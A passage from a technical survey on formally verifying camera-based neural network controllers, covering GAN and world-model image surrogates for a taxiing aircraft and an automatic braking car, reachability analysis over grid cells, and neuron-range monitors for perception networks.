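The proofs described so far concern a network's output for one image at a time. When a network steers a vehicle, each output affects the next camera image. One wrong output may do no harm, but several small errors in a row can take the vehicle off the road. A safety proof for this closed loop has to follow the vehicle through a sequence of images. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing.

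### From the aircraft's position to a steering angle

The aircraft's state consists of p, its distance in metres from the runway's centreline, and θ, the angle between its heading and the centreline. The network has to estimate both from the image.

The camera's frames are too large for the verification tools, so the system shrinks them first. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes the procedure. A program resizes the frame to 128 by 256 pixels, converts it to greyscale and divides it into 128 squares. It then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which gives an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Using only the brightest pixels probably helps thin white markings stand out from the asphalt. The network that reads this image has just 32 ReLUs in three hidden layers. A fixed formula turns its estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering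 angle in degrees:

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂.

To describe the possible images, Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN, whose generator G receives the state along with two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂. The latent numbers account for differences between frames taken at the same p and θ, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. If C is the controller, including the steering formula, the joined network computes

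φ = C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)).

The combined network has four inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128. Two of the four are the aircraft's position and heading, so a verifier can put the steering angle into the equations of motion and calculate where the aircraft goes. Toledo and colleagues joined a decoder to a network in the same way, but none of their inputs had a physical meaning.

Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, then trained a smaller, fully connected network to imitate it. They used the smaller network in the proof because it was easier to verify. The tiny images probably made training easier too, since Byun and colleagues could not get realistic taxiing pictures from their VAE.

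### Following one cell for a second

Katz and colleagues covered positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30° to 30° with a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in all. Each cell is about 17 centimetres wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, a verification tool computes a range that contains every steering angle the joined network can produce from any state in the cell and any allowed pair of latent numbers. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft could reach next:

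p′ = p + v·Δt·sin θ
θ′ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ.

The speed v is 5 metres per second, and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak give the time step Δt as 0.05 seconds and say the controller chooses a new steering angle φ once a second. Each angle therefore applies for 20 time steps.

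For example, in the cell where p is between −5.50 and −5.33 metres and θ is between 0° and 0.47°, the formula would give steering angles between 3.7° and 4.1° if the estimates were perfect. The network's estimates vary with the image, so suppose the tool returns a wider range, from 3° to 5°.

1. Over one second, the heading increases by tan φ radians, which is 3.0° at the lower end of the steering range and 5.0° at the upper end. The new heading lies between 3.0° and 5.5°.
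2. The aircraft moves sideways by 0.25·sin θ metres at each update. Adding up the 20 updates gives a shift of 0.12 to 0.25 metres towards the centreline, so the new position lies between −5.38 and −5.08 metres.
3. This rectangle touches three columns and six rows of the grid. All 18 of those cells count as reachable.

The rectangle has an area of about nine cells, and rounding outwards to whole cells doubles it. The rectangle itself is also larger than necessary, because its upper edge combines the largest heading in the cell with the strongest steering, whereas the controller steers less when the aircraft already points further towards the centre. Both simplifications keep the proof sound, but the excess grows at every step. In Cai and colleagues' rerun of the method, one cell also led to 18 cells after the first step and 55 after the second.

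### Repeating until nothing changes

Once every cell has a list of possible successors, a program can work out where the aircraft can go. It starts from a set of cells, replaces them with all their successors and repeats. If the set stops changing, the aircraft can never leave it. The program can also work backwards to find the safe starting cells. It marks every cell that extends past the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centreline, then marks every cell with a marked successor until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway.

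Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states and comes close to the centre within 16 seconds. It approaches the centre this quickly in large part because of the steering formula. According to the equations, an aircraft that starts 10 metres off centre and points straight ahead would be within about a quarter of a metre of the centre after 16 seconds if the network's estimates were perfect. The proof shows that errors in those estimates cannot prevent the aircraft from approaching the centre, even if the worst possible generated image appears at every step. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because conditions such as the light would not change arbitrarily from one second to the next.

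An aircraft that stays close to the centreline may not settle on it. In Cai and colleagues' rerun, the set of reachable cells stopped changing after 22 seconds, when it still contained 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) analysed a modified version of the system in which each state produces a single image. It found two stable fixed points, states to which the aircraft returns after a small disturbance, and at least one of them is off the centreline.

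For the remaining starting cells, the result is inconclusive. The computed set of reachable cells extends beyond the edge of the runway, but the real aircraft might never go there. Some of these starting cells are unsafe. For example, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres off centre and heading 10° outwards crosses the edge in about a tenth of a second, before any steering could help. From other cells the aircraft may be safe, and the computed set crosses the edge only because it accumulates overestimates. Simulation can settle some of the inconclusive cells by finding a path that leaves the runway.

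Cai and colleagues show how much the result depends on the method of calculation. They kept the relationship between heading and steering within each step, and computed two control steps together before rounding to whole cells. This reduced the final set from 661 cells to 240, with the same aircraft, controller and generator. An extended version, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), includes two variations, one with cells twice as wide and twice as high, and the other with a controller that had less training. The original method could not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway in either variation, but the two-step method could. The two-step method took 3,955 hours of machine time, compared with 51 for the one-step version.

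The proof also checks the aircraft's position only at discrete moments, so in principle the aircraft could cross the runway edge and return between two of them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) therefore analyses the same taxiing system without dividing time into steps. The joined network has also become a standard test problem. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, verifiers must show that the network's output stays within a margin of a simpler linear approximation.

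### The images behind the guarantee

All these results apply to images made by the generator, so what they prove depends on how it was trained. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft crosses that stretch in 40 seconds. An unchanging set of reachable cells would normally mean that the aircraft stays safe indefinitely, but after 40 seconds the camera is filming runway that was not in the training images. The guarantee extends further only if the rest of the runway looks much the same. A taxiway junction, a patch of repaired surface or different markings could break that assumption.

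The other important choice was to restrict both latent numbers to values between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues did this because the generator produced artefacts towards the edges of the range. The restriction excludes 36% of pairs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It removes images that no camera would record and makes the property easier to prove, but it could also remove some realistic images if the generator makes them only from latent values near the edges.

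The limit of 0.8 does not correspond to any physical condition, such as an amount of glare or a range of sun angles, so an engineer cannot compare it with the operational design domain. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the problem to the purpose of latent variables, which is to make generated images varied, whereas verification requires small sets of images with a clear physical meaning.

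The generated images also need to be checked against the physical inputs. If the generator receives p = 3 but draws the runway as it would look from p = 3.5, the proof uses the wrong image for that position. A controller that correctly estimates the position shown in the image would appear to be wrong by half a metre. This is the closed-loop version of a problem that Riccio and Tonella found in test images, some of which no longer matched their labels.

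### Measuring which images the generator misses

To check the generator's coverage, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image x is from the nearest image that the generator can make:

d(x) = min ‖x − G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)‖,

where the minimum is over inputs that the generator may receive. They call this a recall measure. Unlike the estimates that draw balls around samples, it searches for the closest image directly and gives a distance for each training image instead of one score for the whole collection.

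The measure revealed that one generator had dropped part of the runway markings. Training images with those markings were far from anything the generator could produce. Someone looking only at generated images could easily have missed the omission, because a runway with a marking missing still looks like a runway. The omission might have made a proof succeed, as it might with a blurry decoder that leaves out glasses.

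The measure supports the safety proof only if the nearest image comes from the same position and heading as x. An identical image generated for a point two metres away does not help, because the proof does not cover that image at the position where the camera would record it.

Even when d(x) is small, x lies outside the verified set unless d(x) is zero, so the controller might respond to it differently. The effect depends on which pixels differ. A slight error spread over the asphalt may leave the estimates unchanged, while an error of the same total size in a few pixels of a marking may shift them noticeably. Verifying a margin around the generated images would cover such images too, but it would reintroduce the 128 pixel variables.

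The measure also compares the generator's images with the images it was trained on. New frames from the same simulator would be a harder test, and frames from a real aircraft would be harder still. A low distance also doesn't mean that a generator is the best available. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that smaller generators of a different design reproduced the simulator's taxiing images more faithfully.

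### Generating an image from position alone

A simple scene may not need latent numbers. If the image contains only a painted line, the camera's position and direction determine nearly everything in it. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used this idea in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* to check a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker.

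Their decoder G takes two numbers, the distance d to the line and the car's angle θ to it, and produces an image of 16 by 16 pixels. It learned to do so from 10,000 labelled pictures from a driving simulator, which a program had cropped, reduced to pure black and white and shrunk. The geometry therefore determines the decoder's inputs, but the drawing itself is still learned. If P is the network under verification, the property for each cell of distances and angles is

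for all (d, θ) in the cell: |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

The true distance is one of the decoder's inputs, so a proof can show that the network's estimate is close to the truth, not merely that it stays the same. A counterexample is a specific distance and angle, so engineers can look for a pattern in the failures without inspecting pictures.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. The solver proved the property in 218 of them, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in the other 126. This took 208 hours, even though the decoder had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The failures clustered close to the line at negative angles and far from it at positive ones.

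This decoder makes one image for each position, so it leaves out wear, shadows and dirt. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added breaks of varying width to the line and trained a conditional VAE with one latent number to represent them. They had to limit the encoder's size, because otherwise changing the latent number also changed the line's apparent position. They also needed a new perception network, because the first did not work on broken lines, and they raised the permitted error to 0.5 metres. Even with the larger tolerance, the share of cells the solver proved fell from 55% to 37% (89 of 242). It found counterexamples in 88 cells and left 65 undecided.

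The decoder and the perception network in the first experiment trained on the same 10,000 pictures. If those pictures lack some feature of real roads, neither network has trained on it, and the proof cannot reveal the omission. The proof also covers only the distance estimate. Determining whether an error of 25 centimetres would take the car out of its lane would require equations of motion like those in the taxiing study.

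### Writing the camera as a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, verified a network that controls an aircraft's pitch during landing. They used no training data and instead computed the images with a formula for an ideal pinhole camera. The scene consists of two straight lines, the left and right edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. Each image has 16 by 16 pixels, and each pixel is either on or off.

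Projecting a scene onto a camera image requires dividing by distance, which makes faraway objects look smaller, but a ReLU network cannot divide exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry change the coordinates so that the division happens before the network. They describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image. A pixel should then be on if the line between those end points crosses any of the pixel's four sides.

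This test needs only the signs of a few sums. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0,

and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Repeating the test for all four sides takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 for each runway edge. The weights follow directly from the camera's focal length and the positions of the pixels. Such a generator cannot forget a runway marking in the way that a GAN can, and an engineer can replace the camera by recalculating the weights.

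The network cannot produce exactly the same images as the pinhole camera for every input, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, but a pixel that is either on or off changes abruptly when a line crosses its side. The crossing test also misses any line short enough to fit inside a single pixel. The first discrepancy matters more for a proof because the runway edges cross new pixels throughout the landing.

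They divided the new coordinate space into 4,096 cubes. They worked out how much the controller's output could vary within a cube without endangering the landing, then used a verifier to check that the joined network stays within that limit. Each check took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. They plotted times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and reported that the controller is safe.

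The safety property is narrow. It requires the aircraft to avoid one dangerous state, with a given position, altitude and pitch, and the analysis covers only two seconds of flight, in 20 steps of a tenth of a second. The model also assumes that the aircraft flies at constant speed and always points towards the runway. By comparison, Katz and colleagues' property covers the entire edge of the runway, and the aircraft's movement for as long as the images stay similar.

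### What more exact images cost

| | Katz and colleagues | Serrano and colleagues | Santa Cruz and Shoukry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | GAN trained on simulator frames | Decoder trained on simulator frames | Camera formula |
| Image size | 8 × 16 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 |
| Variation at a fixed position | Two latent numbers | None, or a break in the line | None |
| Proved property | Aircraft stays on the runway | Distance estimate is accurate | Landing avoids one dangerous state |

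Santa Cruz and Shoukry's images are determined most exactly by the aircraft's position, but they look the least like photographs. They contain no asphalt, shadows or sensor noise, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise as a limitation. A controller could pass this check and still mistake a strip of wet tarmac for the runway's edge. The GAN can represent whatever variation in surface and light the simulator does, but it isn't guaranteed to place every marking correctly. The decoder that Serrano and colleagues trained has some of both weaknesses, because it could misplace the line it learns to draw and it leaves out most other detail.

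More detailed geometry can narrow this gap. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that builds the scene from triangles, as computer graphics programs do, and divides the possible camera positions into regions within which the camera records exactly the same image. The controller has to run only once per region. But the number of regions can be huge, and road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges already took about an hour. A later version that handles ranges of images together scales much better.

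Mitra and colleagues also describe a way to combine geometry with learning. It starts from a model of what the sensor would record under perfect conditions, then learns from real data how actual recordings differ. They tested it on a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, but not yet on a scene as complex as an airport. For the taxiing aircraft, such a model could calculate the position of every marking, so a generator would only have to produce the asphalt, the light and the camera noise. The recall measure would still be necessary, because a generator can miss a kind of shadow as easily as a painted line.

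## Verifying an automatic braking system on generated camera frames

The network that steered the taxiing aircraft read images of 128 grey pixels, in which little mattered except painted lines. Cai and colleagues tried the same kind of proof on a more complex scene, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The camera frames come from the driving simulator CARLA and have 32 by 32 pixels, in grey or colour. Their proof left more than a third of the starting states undecided. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them for the grey frames and most for a colour version.

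### The car and its camera

The car's state consists of its distance d from the obstacle, between 0 and 60 metres, and its speed v, between 0 and 30 metres per second. Every 0.05 seconds, the model updates both:

d′ = d − 0.05·v
v′ = v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u),

where u is the braking command, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). One network estimates the distance from the camera frame, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into u. The property is that v reaches zero before d does. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres wide and 0.3 m/s high, and tried to prove the property for each cell.

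A conditional GAN replaces the camera and generates frames from the distance and four latent numbers, which came from a standard normal distribution in training. For the proof, Cai and colleagues restricted each latent number to between −0.01 and 0.01. A normally distributed number falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. For any given distance, the proof therefore covers only a tiny part of the variety the generator learned to produce.

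### Why short time steps make the proof harder

As in the taxiing study, the method calculates which cells the car can reach from each cell, then works backwards from the collisions. Cai and colleagues improved it with composition and unrolling. Composition adds the equations of motion to the joined network as a final layer, so the verifier bounds the next distance and speed directly. This excludes many of the impossible combinations that made the taxiing proof overestimate which cells were reachable. Unrolling chains several copies of the loop into one network, so the method rounds outwards to whole cells only once every few steps.

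Rounding causes more trouble here because the car moves so little in 0.05 seconds. A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at just under 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step. But if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it enters the next cell, and the computed set must then include all of that cell. Without braking, the car also loses only 0.13 m/s per step, less than the height of a cell, so rounding can restore its original speed. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the car would have stopped within 3 centimetres.

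Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe with one step between roundings. They then tried longer chains and slower controllers. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells they proved safe, and it corrects two labels that are swapped in the appendix to the extended version.

| Commands per second | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
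| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |

The number of proofs depends mainly on the time between roundings. Two steps at 20 commands per second and one step at 10 both cover a tenth of a second and give almost the same count. A slower controller is therefore easier to verify, but it brakes slightly worse. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells at 20 commands per second and in 3,617 at 5.

At the intended rate of 20 commands per second, the analysis verified 2,669 cells, falsified 3,463 and left 3,868 unresolved. Chains of more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time. For colour frames, Cai and colleagues used larger networks with attention layers, which relate each part of an image to every other part. They reported results for these networks only at 10 commands per second, where three-step chains left 7.8% of the cells unresolved after about 3,600 hours of computation.

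### The sun's altitude as an input

The GAN's latent numbers, like those in the taxiing study, have no physical meaning. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a "stochastic world model", an image generator whose inputs are the car's state and a few physical quantities. For the colour frames, they used one physical quantity, the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. An engineer can compare this range with the operational design domain.

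The state determines the layout of the picture, and the physical quantities z change its appearance. If h is one channel of an intermediate image, the model replaces it with

(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model does this once near the end of the network and once on the image itself. Because each channel gets a single scale and a single shift, the sun can brighten or fade patterns but cannot move them. The model can therefore only approximate a lengthening shadow by blending fixed patterns.

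Akinwande and colleagues trained the model directly on pairs of simulator frames and known conditions, without a discriminator. The colour model has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train. All its frames come from one simulated town, and it has no input for rain or fog. The sun stayed still during each training drive, but the proof allows conditions to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, as in the taxiing study. This includes conditions that don't change, so a successful proof also covers every fixed sun altitude.

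They compared the surrogates on frames held out from the world models' training. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower RMSE and higher SSIM are better.

| Frames | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN used in the proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
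| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

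The taxiing results are more convincing than the braking results. In the taxiing comparison, the small GAN did worse than a world model about a fifth of its size, even though its training had included the test frames. The setup of the braking comparison favours the world models. Akinwande and colleagues rendered new frames for it, while the GANs had been trained on an unpublished set that may look different. The colour world model also received the sun's true altitude for each frame, whereas the GANs got only the central value of their latent range. Even the best braking model's images are far from exact, with an RMSE equivalent to about 30 of the 256 brightness levels.

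For a proof, the distance from each real frame to the nearest image in the verified set also matters more than the error at the centre of the latent range. The recall measure from the taxiing study would give that distance.

### Five ways to decide a cell

Akinwande and colleagues start with cheap analyses and use the more expensive ones on the cells that remain.

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values from each cell, followed by a more targeted search. A single confirmed crash marks the whole cell as falsified.
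2. Forward analysis computes bounds on the possible images, then on the braking command, then on the next state, and repeats this for up to 238 steps. It verifies the cell if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.
3. Optimisation and refinement tighten the bounds, partly by cutting the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to 36. The cell counts as verified only if every piece does.
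4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one calculation, like unrolling, to keep track of how the states at different steps depend on one another.
5. Backward analysis starts from the collisions and computes a set that contains every state from which the car could still crash in the time left. If the forward bounds at some step do not overlap this set, the cell is safe.

The bounds consist of straight lines above and below each part of the network, as the same researchers explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026). For example, if the input x of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75·(x + 1) and at least αx for any α from 0 to 1. Every choice of α gives a sound bound, so the program can search for the values that give the tightest result. The world model also multiplies two varying quantities, a scale s and a pixel value h. If their lowest values are s₀ and h₀, then (s −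 s₀)(h − h₀) cannot be negative, which gives

s·h ≥ s₀·h + h₀·s − s₀·h₀.

The right side is linear in s and h, as the verifier requires, and similar inequalities give the other bounds.

The table shows how many cells each analysis decided. The grey results use the GAN from Cai and colleagues, and the colour results use the world model.

| Outcome | Grey frames, GAN | Colour frames, world model |
|---|---|---|
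| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by optimisation and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

On grey frames, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and left none unresolved. All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved were safe, so the earlier method failed on these because of its overestimates. One likely reason for the improvement is that forward analysis carries its bounds from step to step without rounding them to the grid. Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

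The grey benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), nearly all spent on the cells that had been open. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 hours for the earlier method, but the extended version of the earlier study gives that figure for the slower controller, which issues 10 commands per second. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the proofs are safe from rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

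The verification on grey frames is complete, but it uses the least faithful images in the comparison, which have an SSIM of 0.449 and hardly vary at a given distance. The verification on colour frames uses better images and a named condition. It resolved 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells. Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells are as hard as they were on grey frames.

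### Crashes that no controller could prevent

A falsified cell is not always the controller's fault, because some starting states are too fast and too close for any brakes. Full braking slows the car by 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes

v²/(2 · 7.93) = v²/15.86 metres.

From 30 m/s this is 56.7 metres. The share of starting states with less room than that is

(1/1800) · ∫ v²/15.86 dv = 30³/(3 · 15.86 · 1800) ≈ 31.5%,

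where the integral runs from 0 to 30 and 1,800 is the area of the whole range, 60 times 30. The benchmark moves the car in steps, each at the speed it had when the step began. This adds about 0.025·v metres to the stopping distance and raises the share to 32.2%.

The procedure falsified 34.6% of the cells, but subtracting 32.2% from this would overstate the controller's failures, because one crash is enough to falsify a whole cell. Applying the stopping distance to each cell gives a better division:

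| Type of cell | Number |
|---|---|
| No state can be saved | 3,124 |
| Some states can be saved, others cannot | 195 |
| Every state can be saved, but the controller crashes from at least one | 145 |
| Verified, and some braking is necessary | 2,760 |
| Verified, and safe even if the car never brakes | 3,776 |

These counts depend slightly on how the two constants were rounded. About 96% of the falsified cells contain at least one state from which no controller could avoid a crash. The controller is clearly at fault in only 145 cells, or 1.5% of the grid. It may also crash from some of the avoidable states in the 195 mixed cells, but those states cover an area of only about 104 cells. So at most 2.5% of the starting states lead to avoidable crashes.

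The verified total is less impressive given the last row of the table. The model car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even without braking, much more than a real car does when coasting, so more than half of the 6,536 verified cells would be safe with the camera switched off. Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 cells, fewer than the 3,776 that need no braking. A proof is informative about the vision network only in cells where braking matters. In 2,905 cells, the car needs braking to stay safe and can always be kept safe with it. The controller is proved safe in 95% of these cells.

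On grey frames, backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, only two fewer than the 3,776 that need no braking. It may have mostly verified the cells where the controller's choices make no difference. On colour frames, however, it verified 4,216 cells, so at least 440 of those required some braking.

### The cost of attention layers

The colour benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues mostly solved is easier than the original. They replaced the released perception network, which has attention layers, with a convolutional one, because verifiers still compute poor bounds for attention. They could not use the original GAN with attention either, because the resulting problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, the large graphics processor on which they ran all the proofs. To measure how much attention hinders verification, they ran the verifier for about 10 GPU-hours on each of three perception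 networks, using the same group of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

For networks of similar size and accuracy, attention roughly doubled the verification time per cell, from about 5 minutes to 11. The network of the released size took almost an hour per cell, but its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. An engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore have to accept less accurate distance estimates.

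### One image for each state

Removing the latent numbers altogether, as Serrano and colleagues did for the lane marker, also makes the proof easier. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder that makes exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. It was tested on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. The simulators for these problems draw simple pictures with no changes in light or weather, so one image per state is a reasonable model there, though it would not be on a real road.

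Training minimises two errors at once. One is the pixel error, with extra weight on dark pixels because the important objects are usually darker than the background. The other is

‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²,

where C is the controller, I is the true image and Î is the decoder's version. This makes the controller respond to the generated image as it would to the true one, even if some pixels are wrong. It also ties the surrogate to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller should retrain the surrogate too. Akinwande and colleagues deliberately avoided this and fitted their model to the images alone.

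The deterministic decoder followed the simulators more closely than a GAN did, and it had no latent numbers for the verifier to bound. On the pendulum, the verifier proved success for 93% of the cells from which the controller actually succeeded, compared with 76% when it used the GAN. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a later version of the paper, Geng and colleagues measured where the remaining overestimates come from. In each of four problems, the decoder and controller together caused an average of between 67% and 78% of the overestimate, and the equations of motion caused the rest. On one of the four, a braking system in which brake strength also varies, their best method still left 56% of the starting region undecided after 800 seconds.

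### From the surrogate to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the surrogate only on simulated frames. They cite work by Ward and colleagues in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems. That is a good reason to take counterexamples seriously, but a safety proof requires every failure that the real camera could cause to occur in the world model too.

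The December 2025 paper by Geng and colleagues tries to supply a statistical link. From each of k random starting states, they run the system once with true images and once with generated ones, and record the largest difference between the two paths:

δ = max over t of ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖₁,

where sₜ and ŝₜ are the states at step t, and the norm adds up the absolute differences in position, speed and so on. They sort the k values and take the one at rank 0.95·(k + 1), rounded up. By a standard result called conformal prediction, a new run from the same distribution of starting states stays within this bound with a probability of at least 95%. Geng and colleagues then widen the final reachable set by the bound and check whether all of it still lies inside the goal.

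| | Pole on cart | Car on hill | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% bound, GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| 95% bound, deterministic decoder | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Successful cells proved, without widening | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Successful cells proved, with widening | 13% | 94% | 65% |

The paper is inconsistent about what its recall score counts, but this is the only reading under which widening the sets would lower the score. The pole must stay within 12° of upright, and a bound of 0.093 radians uses up 5.3° of that, which explains why so few proofs still held. The car on the hill lost almost no proofs.

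The 95% applies to a run started at random from the whole region, so the remaining 5% of runs could all begin in the same few cells, which an engineer might have counted as proved. The "real" images in these experiments also come from a simulator, so the bound relates one simulation to another. With photographs from a vehicle, the same calculation would relate the simulation to real images, but only for conditions like those in which the photographs were taken. The later version of the paper drops this step and leaves it for future work.

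In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend the approach of calculating images from the camera's optics. For a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign, they train a network to estimate the camera's position and angle, with a guaranteed limit on its error. The guarantee holds as long as the black-and-white camera image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Engineers can check this condition on recorded frames with a known camera position, but they cannot be sure that the next frame will meet it. In tests on a traffic sign with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, the errors stayed within the guaranteed limit.

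A surrogate can also be built from photographs of the real place. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works on scenes made of small coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, which a program can learn from camera images. It bounds every image a camera could record of such a scene from a continuous range of positions. Learning the scene from photographs avoids the gap between a simulated town and a real one, but the bounds apply to the learned scene, which may contain errors.

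*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes the gap between simulation and deployment as a key challenge for all research on perception-based controllers. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the errors in the estimated state instead of generating images, then checks that model against data from the new environment.

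## Verification without a model of the images

The proofs about taxiing and braking depend on generated images that nobody has formally tied to a real camera. Some researchers avoid generated images and describe the relevant input space using either the values the network's neurons take on real images or the size of the errors in its output. In most of these methods, the verifier analyses only the last few layers, or none, so the network and its images can be much larger.

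### Recording what the last layers receive

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), examined a driving network that Audi developed. It reads a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation, without first locating lanes and other vehicles. One required property was that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The researchers could not define a right bend in terms of pixels, so they defined it using neurons near the output.

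1. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Have people label whether the road bends right in each training image, and train a small network, the recogniser, to give the same answer from that layer's neurons.
3. Ask a verifier whether any combination of values within the recorded ranges makes the recogniser answer "yes" while the remaining layers suggest steering far left.
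4. In use, check every new image and raise a warning if a neuron leaves its range.

If n is the vector of neuron values, S the recorded set, h the recogniser and g the remaining layers, the verifier has to prove

for all n in S: h(n) = 1 → g(n) is not far left.

Step 4 is necessary because S comes from a finite number of images. A new image may push a neuron outside the recorded range, and the proof does not cover that case. Bounds that hold for every array of pixels would make the monitor unnecessary, but Cheng and colleagues report that verification starting from all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture. With the monitor, an image belongs to the relevant input space if the network's late neurons stay in range. The validators based on reconstruction error also reject unfamiliar images, but they need a second network,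 whereas the monitor needs only a few comparisons.

The monitor will sometimes raise false alarms. If a new image comes from the same source as N recorded ones, the chance that it sets a new maximum for a given neuron is at most 1/(N + 1), and the same bound applies to a new minimum. With 100 neurons and 100,000 recorded images, at most 0.2% of new images would trigger a warning. At ten images a second, that could mean one warning every 50 seconds on average.

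### Combinations that no image produces

Separate ranges can admit far too much. Suppose the layer has two neurons, a and b, every image shows a right bend, and the remaining layers steer right by 10(a − b) + 5 degrees. Four training images give these values:

| Image | a | b | Steering to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4° |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6° |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4° |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 6° |

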